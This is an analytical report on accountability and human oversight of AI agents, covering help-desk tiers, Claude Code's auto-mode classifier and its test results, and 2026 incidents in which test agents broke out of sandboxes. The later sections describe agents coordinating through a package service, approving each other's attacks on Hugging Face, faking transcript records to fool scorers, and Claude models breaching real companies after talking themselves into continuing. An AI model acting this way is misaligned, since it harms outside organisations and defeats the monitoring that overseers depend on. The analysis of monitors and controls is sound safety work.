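| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose, then act if an engineer approves |
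| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

To see who answers for an error, it helps to follow one imaginary ticket through each tier.

An employee writes that she has forgotten her password. The agent proposes a reset, she confirms, and the ticket closes without an engineer. The agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. Now suppose the request came from an impostor. An engineer can reset the password again in a minute, but she can't undo the impostor's reading of the employee's email. Dayos's claim that errors in this tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible is therefore true only of the password. The employee confirmed nothing, and the auditor may never see this ticket. That leaves two groups accountable: those who decided that password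 resets need no engineer and those who designed the identity check. Under IMDA's division of duties, these would be a leader and the product team. Dayos doesn't say who signed off on the scores.

In the second ticket, the payroll system has stopped receiving data from the personnel system. The agent reads the logs, queries both systems, decides that someone has renamed a field, and proposes a correction. An engineer approves it. The correction uses the wrong field, and forty people get the wrong pay. The engineer has to explain why she approved it, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she could see. If the agent's summary left out the log entry that pointed elsewhere, the product team has to explain the summary, because she could have caught the mistake only by repeating the diagnosis, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her.

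The third ticket is a request to change the company firewall so that a new supplier can connect. This is a security change, so the agent passes it to an engineer, who does the work. If the change lets an attacker in, she and her managers are responsible, as they would have been before Dayos had an agent.

The agent can still cause an error in the third tier by putting a ticket in the wrong tier. People set the tier for each type of ticket, but the agent decides which type a ticket is, and the types overlap. An employee who asks to see the finance folder is making an access request (Tier 1), but granting it modifies her permissions (Tier 3). Dayos probably means routine access in Tier 1 and more powerful rights in Tier 3, though it doesn't say so. IMDA's preference for fixed limits suggests giving the agent an account that can grant only a short list of standard permissions, so that a misread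 ticket would fail harmlessly.

The three scoring questions also leave out how often the agent gets a type of ticket wrong, and Dayos doesn't say that tickets with a low confidence score go to an engineer. The question about human review is ambiguous. If nobody could realistically review an action, that is a reason to automate it when mistakes do little harm, but a reason to forbid it when they do serious harm.

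The law on liability for an agent's mistakes is less settled than the company's tiers. Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that when a reporter asked about liability at the launch, the minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to say how it would work. On 7 May, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that courts can apply existing tort and contract law, and that it was still studying whether there are gaps in accountability. In August, an MP asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy autonomous agents. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on oversight but did not state a standard. An employee who lost money in the payroll error would therefore have to rely on general law, whereas the EU's AI Act gives deployers of some systems specific duties.

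### MSD's condition for more autonomy

Dayos sorts tickets, while the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts the agents themselves. It assigns each agent one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle get an impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate.

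MSD doesn't consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels. It won't allow them until it has software that enforces policies while agents run, similar to what Kaptein and colleagues propose. Dayos also expects to reconsider parts of Tier 3 as safeguards improve, but it gives only examples of what might persuade it. MSD's condition is easier for an auditor to check and harder for an impatient manager to get around, though the software could still enforce poor rules. MSD was still building the software when the framework came out, so there are no results yet.

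MSD's levels are also coarser. An agent that resets passwords and changes firewalls would get one level for both tasks, while Dayos can automate one and forbid the other. A large company could reasonably use both methods, with levels to decide which agents to approve and tiers to decide what each agent may do.

MSD has a separate rule for agents built into other companies' software. By default, these agents can act only within the vendor's own product, because the vendor may not have tested what happens when they act in other systems.

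### What a low override rate means

IMDA suggests checking whether human oversight works by measuring the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that people are approving proposals without properly checking them, and quick responses may mean that they are tired or too trusting.

A low override rate may also mean that the agent is good. Suppose two companies each have an agent that sends engineers 300 diagnoses a month. At the first company, 2% are wrong, and the engineers reject all six. At the second, 10% are wrong, but the engineers reject only six of the 30. Both companies report an override rate of 2%, but the second applies 24 bad fixes every month.

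*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends planting known errors among the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would distinguish the two companies. With 20 planted errors, the first company's engineers should catch all or nearly all, and the second company's about four. The test adds work, since the system must stop a planted fix from taking effect if somebody approves it. It also gives little information about whether reviewers would catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

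Reid and colleagues also want to cap each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. This seems more useful than timing responses, because it can prevent hurried approvals by limiting the workload that causes them.

IMDA also recommends using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, because this may be a sign of compromised oversight. This could backfire in a team where most reviewers approve everything, because the analysis would flag the engineer who reads the logs and rejects some requests.

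### How much the case studies prove

Dayos, which sells the platform the case study describes, publishes neither an override rate nor an error rate for its agent, and it doesn't say what the biweekly audits found. The 60% figure measures how much work the agent handles, not how well it does that work. Similarly, the compliance company Cyber Sierra reports that its agent cut the work on a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but doesn't say how many of the answers were right.

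This follows from how IMDA collects its examples. It invites companies to submit their own experiences, ideally ones that demonstrate part of the framework, and a company whose agent had locked staff out of their accounts would have little reason to apply. Some of the examples don't fit the framework's advice. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, runs 26 internal agents in a system designed to have access to as much information as possible. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege, although the company restricts the agent that talks to outsiders.

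The most informative case is a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, because it reports failures that an organisation would want to find before deployment. In one test, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details. It included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. In another test, the agent sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses.

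Evidence is also scarce outside Singapore. Reid and colleagues write that public databases mostly capture dramatic failures, while the subtle ones that companies find internally go unreported. The case studies are therefore good evidence that companies can organise work this way, but only weak evidence that this prevents harm.

### When one agent files a ticket with another

Scoring each type of ticket separately also misses failures that arise between agents. Suppose Dayos had a second agent that prepares for new employees' arrival but cannot grant access to anything. It files a ticket asking the help desk to give a contractor access to the payroll folder. The help-desk agent treats this as an access request, proposes to grant it, and asks the user to confirm. The user is the second agent, so it confirms its own request without the human confirmation that Tier 1 relies on as a safeguard.

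Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy, meaning an agent that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Agents built on language models are especially prone to it because they tend to assume requests are legitimate. The remedy is to check at each sensitive action whether someone with the right authority wants it.

A second agent may also be a weaker check than it appears. Dayos says verification by several agents might open up parts of Tier 3. But Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They recommend using different models for checking, but caution that this helps only somewhat.

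In the hardest cases, harm occurs although no single step is wrong. One agent gives a contractor a standard application, another extends her contract, and a third shares a salary file with everyone who has that application. Each action is minor and reversible, so each would score as low risk, but together they let the contractor read her colleagues' salaries. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group, and suggest assigning accountability beforehand to a role, such as the owner of the whole system, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake.

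Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added a section on these problems, which recommends testing agents together as well as separately. The section cites Gradient Institute's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), an earlier study for the same Australian department. Reid and colleagues nevertheless list the framework as guidance for single agents. They also found that few organisations in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents across departments. But agents already interact through shared documents and calendars, so a company can have these problems without having decided to connect its agents.

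## From human approval to automated review: Claude Code

Like GovTech, Anthropic ran into the problem of too many approvals. By default, Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file. GovTech's remedy was a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says a sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users could also turn off every prompt, which avoided the upkeep but left them unprotected.

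Anthropic's compromise is auto mode, in which a language model reviews risky actions in place of the user. At first, users had to choose it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, though the safety data it had published covered only Claude Code.

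OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an option that leaves the final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to the engineer Osmani in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

### Why Anthropic stopped relying on prompts

Approval fatigue sets in when people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users weren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe. A low override rate is as ambiguous here as it was for Singapore's help desks.

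Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python script can run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

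For many users, then, the realistic alternative to automated review was no review. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, but arguably a regression for people who read every request carefully.

### What happens to a proposed action

Claude Code first applies fixed rules that let some actions skip review. Claude can read and search files freely because these tools can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since programmers keep earlier versions and can undo an edit. Users can add narrow permissions, such as one for a program that formats code. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier, the model that reviews actions. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad permissions such as the Python rule, which would let the riskiest commands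 skip the classifier.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data irreversibly, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and deploying to production (the live systems that a business depends on). It also assesses whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

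The classifier bases these decisions on the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's tool calls, with the drawback that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

Because the classifier is a language model, it can't promise the same answer every time, as the policy functions of Kaptein and colleagues must. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

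| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through more of the actions that should have been stopped. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as broader permission than it was. For example, "Clean up the PR" asks Claude to tidy a pull request (a set of changes that a programmer proposes for shared code), but doesn't permit it to overwrite the shared code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

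When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way. For example, someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if a script started the session and no user is available. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty false blocks, so a session that reaches the twenty-block limit has probably run into something unusual.

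There are also "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The main example is sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own prohibitions. People make these decisions before deployment, but they still depend on the classifier to recognise a forbidden action.

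Auto mode also deals with a version of the help-desk problem, in which one agent confirmed its own request. Claude Code can hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instruction looks to the subagent like a message from the user, so everything in it seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wanted. It reviews the subagent's actions again when the subagent returns its work, but can then only add a warning.

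### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a large version of the planted-error test that Reid and colleagues recommend. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

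The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
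| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier approves would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. If people's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. Probably some commands looked harmless to both, though Anthropic doesn't list the commands. The 89.6% figure also assumes that people would check just as carefully if they knew that software had already approved the command, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt.

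People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with the fatigue that everyone expected, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and testers who click quickly may get through more prompts.

The 17% is more surprising than the decline because even testers who had seen few prompts, and can't have been very tired of them, approved about five out of six dangerous commands. So fatigue explains only part of the failure, and showing these testers fewer prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

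Developers may well do better on their own code. A tester in an artificial environment has nothing at stake and might reasonably assume that nothing there can do any damage, while a developer might recognise the name of the database that holds her customers' orders. But even at four times the testers' rate, developers would catch 54%, which is still well below 89%.

The 89% covers only planted commands that were clearly dangerous, so it doesn't show what share of real dangerous actions auto mode stops. Many real cases depend on what the user meant, and an early version of the classifier missed 17% of those. The results also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate partly fills this gap, but it comes from an earlier version of the classifier and from use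 by Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that the classifier missed 12% of deliberately hostile synthetic cases, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to misdirect three Claude models with hidden instructions and never succeeded when auto mode was on. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models even with no extra safeguards.

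### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

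This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them to review high-stakes infrastructure changes carefully themselves. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, so serious accidents would be more common in that mode even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety software flagged. Suppose each mode had ten sessions with serious harm. If the software flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the actual counts. Another bias probably makes auto mode look worse, because it lets Claude work for longer and long sessions have more chances to go wrong. The comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode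 was much worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

### Approving a plan or approving a step

Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more critically.

That is plausible, because Claude presents a plan only once, before doing any work, and in ordinary language. The user knows whether she wants a new login page or a repair to the old one. She may not know what a long shell command will do, and by the fortieth command she has little reason to find out. Anthropic has also found that users tend to want to exercise judgment most over the overall strategy.

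But a high rejection rate doesn't show that users judge plans well. Plans may give them more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want a different approach, without having thought about danger. Nobody has tested how many users would notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. A quick reader could easily miss it if it were the eleventh step of fifteen.

A plan also can't settle questions that come up later. Suppose a developer approves a plan to repair a payroll program, and halfway through, Claude finds that the repair requires changing a table that another team uses and that isn't in the plan. The classifier may detect that the change is risky, but it is weak at determining whether the user's earlier approval covers it. The developer can answer that question in a few seconds if asked.

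People seem most useful at the start, when they choose the goal and the approach, and later for occasional questions about what they meant. Software is better at searching hundreds of commands for a dangerous one. Keeping the later questions rare is difficult. If Claude Code asked the user about every harmless action that the first stage flags, she would get 850 questions in 10,000 actions. With both stages she would get 40, but the second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

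Claude can also ask the user questions on its own initiative. It checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. These questions are useful because the agent may know before anyone else that its instructions don't cover a situation. But they depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty, so an agent that confidently picks the wrong job to cancel won't ask.

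### Stopping an agent instead of approving its actions

In February 2026, before auto mode became the default, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces its main findings, including that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

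These findings fit together if experienced users have changed how they supervise. A user who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Growing trust may not fully explain the change. Anthropic notes, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. The study also doesn't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

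Microsoft puts more weight on people's power to stop an agent. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It would forbid a model to resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists further rules. A model must keep its reasoning visible and must not expand the goals its operators have given it. Any subagents must work under limits at least as strict and obey a shutdown. Users and operators can't override the code's red lines, which include a ban on helping with cyberattacks.

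The draft also requires a model to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This requirement addresses the overeager behaviour that Anthropic built auto mode to catch, in which an agent does something it shouldn't to finish a task. Microsoft opened the draft for six weeks of consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide its models' development from 2027, so there are no results yet to compare with Anthropic's.

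In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument about models from any company. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he thinks companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already limit what such employees can access and log what they do, and Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model. He also wants someone with the right authority to be able to halt a model at any point in its work.

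The draft code calls for training a model not to resist the brake. In his article, Nadella assumes that this training may have failed, or that someone may have compromised the model, so the brake has to work without the model's cooperation. A company can build such a brake by giving a person the power to cancel the agent's credentials or shut down the machine it runs on. Microsoft sells cloud services and software for managing other companies' models, so it would benefit if customers took this advice. The advice is still sound, because people most need the brake when the model won't cooperate.

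Users can still interrupt Claude at any time in auto mode, but this can't replace a check before an irreversible action, because they may not notice the danger in time. According to jc-aiwiki, Claude Code's median turn, the stretch of work before it stops, was 45 seconds, so a user who steps away briefly may return after the agent has deleted something. Nuro, a company that runs research agents overnight in auto mode, has people review the finished work in the morning. Its engineers could presumably stop an agent during the night, but only if they were awake. Claude Code stops and asks for a person if the classifier blocks Claude repeatedly, but nothing alerts anyone if the classifier doesn't recognise the danger.

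Nadella also says that no model should check its own work. Auto mode only partly meets this requirement. The classifier is separate from the agent and can't read its explanations, but both are Claude models. In the study that Reid and colleagues cite, when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This suggests that a reviewer from another company might catch different mistakes. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether the classifier would spot a bad idea that seemed good to another Claude model, because people wrote or chose the dangerous commands.

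### Who answers when nobody clicks "approve"

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up her pull request, and the agent overwrites the shared code's history, destroying two days of a colleague's work. The classifier had identified the danger but treated her instruction as permission. Anthropic has described this kind of mistake.

Under manual approval, the command would have appeared on her screen, and she would probably have clicked "approve". The log would then show that she allowed it. In auto mode she never saw the command. She can explain what she asked for, but not why the software treated the command as part of that request.

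Her company's administrator may have more decisions to explain, because administrators can set the default for everyone, add prohibitions or turn auto mode off entirely. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and somebody there can be asked to justify that decision. The administrator may also have given the agent an account that can overwrite shared history, when one with narrower permissions would have made the accident impossible. That would be a mistake made before deployment, however the command was reviewed.

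Only Anthropic can explain the classifier's mistake, and perhaps not fully. The first stage gives a yes or no without reasons, so when it approves an action, there may be no reasoning to read afterwards. Nadella demands that every meaningful action leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Such a record would help establish what happened, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier approved the action.

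This case doesn't fit Matthias's responsibility gap very well. Nobody foresaw this particular overwrite, but Anthropic foresaw the type of mistake, measured roughly how often it happens and published the result. Neither Anthropic nor a customer who has read that warning can claim to be surprised by such a mistake.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The default rules block production deployments, but a user can authorise one by explicitly asking for it, and it's possible that nobody then reviews the individual commands. If such a change goes wrong in auto mode, the user who left it on has ignored a specific warning, and so has any administrator who required it. The advice assumes that a person who knows the system and has few requests to read will do much better than the testers did. This seems likely, but Anthropic hasn't published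 a test of it. A company that follows the advice should plant some errors to test whether its reviewers catch them.

For routine work, it seems unfair to blame a user who wrote an ordinary instruction and left the default alone. Manual approval would have made her easier to blame without giving her much more control, if she behaved like the testers. Nadella maintains that a model provider's assurances don't relieve the company that deploys the model of its responsibility. Anthropic similarly writes that security depends on every party's choices. Both positions are reasonable for a company with an administrator and a security team, but they are harder to apply to someone on an individual plan, who is user, administrator and deployer at once and may have barely read the notice that switched on auto mode. For her, Anthropic made the most important decision about oversight when it chose the default.

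## When both kinds of control failed: the 2026 tests that reached real systems

The reviewing software in Claude Code and Codex protects people who use finished products. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran agents with such protections switched off to measure how well their models could attack computer systems. The tests were supposed to stay inside closed environments, but agents from both companies broke into the systems of real organisations. Meta has said that one of its models did too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

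### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's ExploitGym test has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

OpenAI staff had set the conditions beforehand. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no channel to the other agents. The one opening was an internal service with internet access, from which agents could download software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had tested the sandbox. They had also left out the safeguards that customers' versions have, because a test of maximum ability would reveal little if software blocked the agents' attempts.

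Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were probably impossible. OpenAI had given many agents very large budgets, so an agent with an impossible task could keep looking for a way round it for days.

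A security tool watched the infrastructure for unusual activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. These monitors didn't run on the ExploitGym tests, so nothing was reading the agents' reasoning when some of them wrote plainly that they were attacking an outside company.

Agents that were stuck discovered they could use the package service to leave each other notes and reach the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

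Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim in the attack was to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

The agents even had a kind of approval gate. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part. At the imaginary help desk, one agent confirmed its own request, but here hundreds of agents could approve each other's requests without involving a person.

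### Five chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had several warnings, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
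| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual account activity, and stolen credentials then matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

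Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's own staff and agents had stopped it by the time OpenAI made the connection.

More monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, responders largely understood what the agents were doing, but the run continued. Eight days later, the leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed.

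OpenAI has therefore changed both its monitoring and its rule for acting on alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when someone needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The events of 19 July show why a fast response matters. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security-monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Pausing the right run at 12:33 would have prevented both, but responders did not yet know which run to pause, because they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by type, and it wants runs to end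 automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

The other changes mostly concern decisions made before a run. OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment, put risky work in more strongly isolated machines and added separate layers of network restriction. It also locked away the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

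Outsiders can check only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its response. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the run continue.

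Records of the agents' actions aren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, a company that wants to reconstruct an incident needs a record its agents can't edit.

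### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. TechSpot attributes this to a misunderstanding and quotes Anthropic's phrase "failure of operational security". All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As in OpenAI's tests, Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

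Anthropic described the incidents in an assessment published on 9 September:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
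- **An internal research model** broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found all four incidents only by searching old transcripts. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6 and dated from January, in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million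 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

So the oversight consisted of inspection up to seven months later. It could still lead to better tests and warnings to the affected organisations, but it couldn't prevent any of the harm. The repository that received the malicious package removed it within an hour.

Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring and its test environments, and outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests include a deliberately misconfigured exercise. METR is to investigate all four incidents, with wider access than it had at OpenAI.

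### A wrong setting and what Claude did with it

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic thought it believed this. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's conduct was also at fault. Claude had interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and it had kept pursuing its task even though this might do harm.

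The best evidence comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results the model had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence outside the task, but during the run it had clearly said that the system was real after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, both with and without the stronger signs. Only telling the model outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original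 route.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% when it came three turns earlier, and 0% without a reminder. These replays began when the model was already misbehaving, so they don't show how well the same reminder would have worked at the start. But since the reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, it would be unwise to rely on a rule written many hours earlier.

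McKerchar, who works in computer security, sees the incidents at both companies mainly as failures of containment. His argument is good because Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation doesn't depend on whether a model correctly identifies its surroundings.

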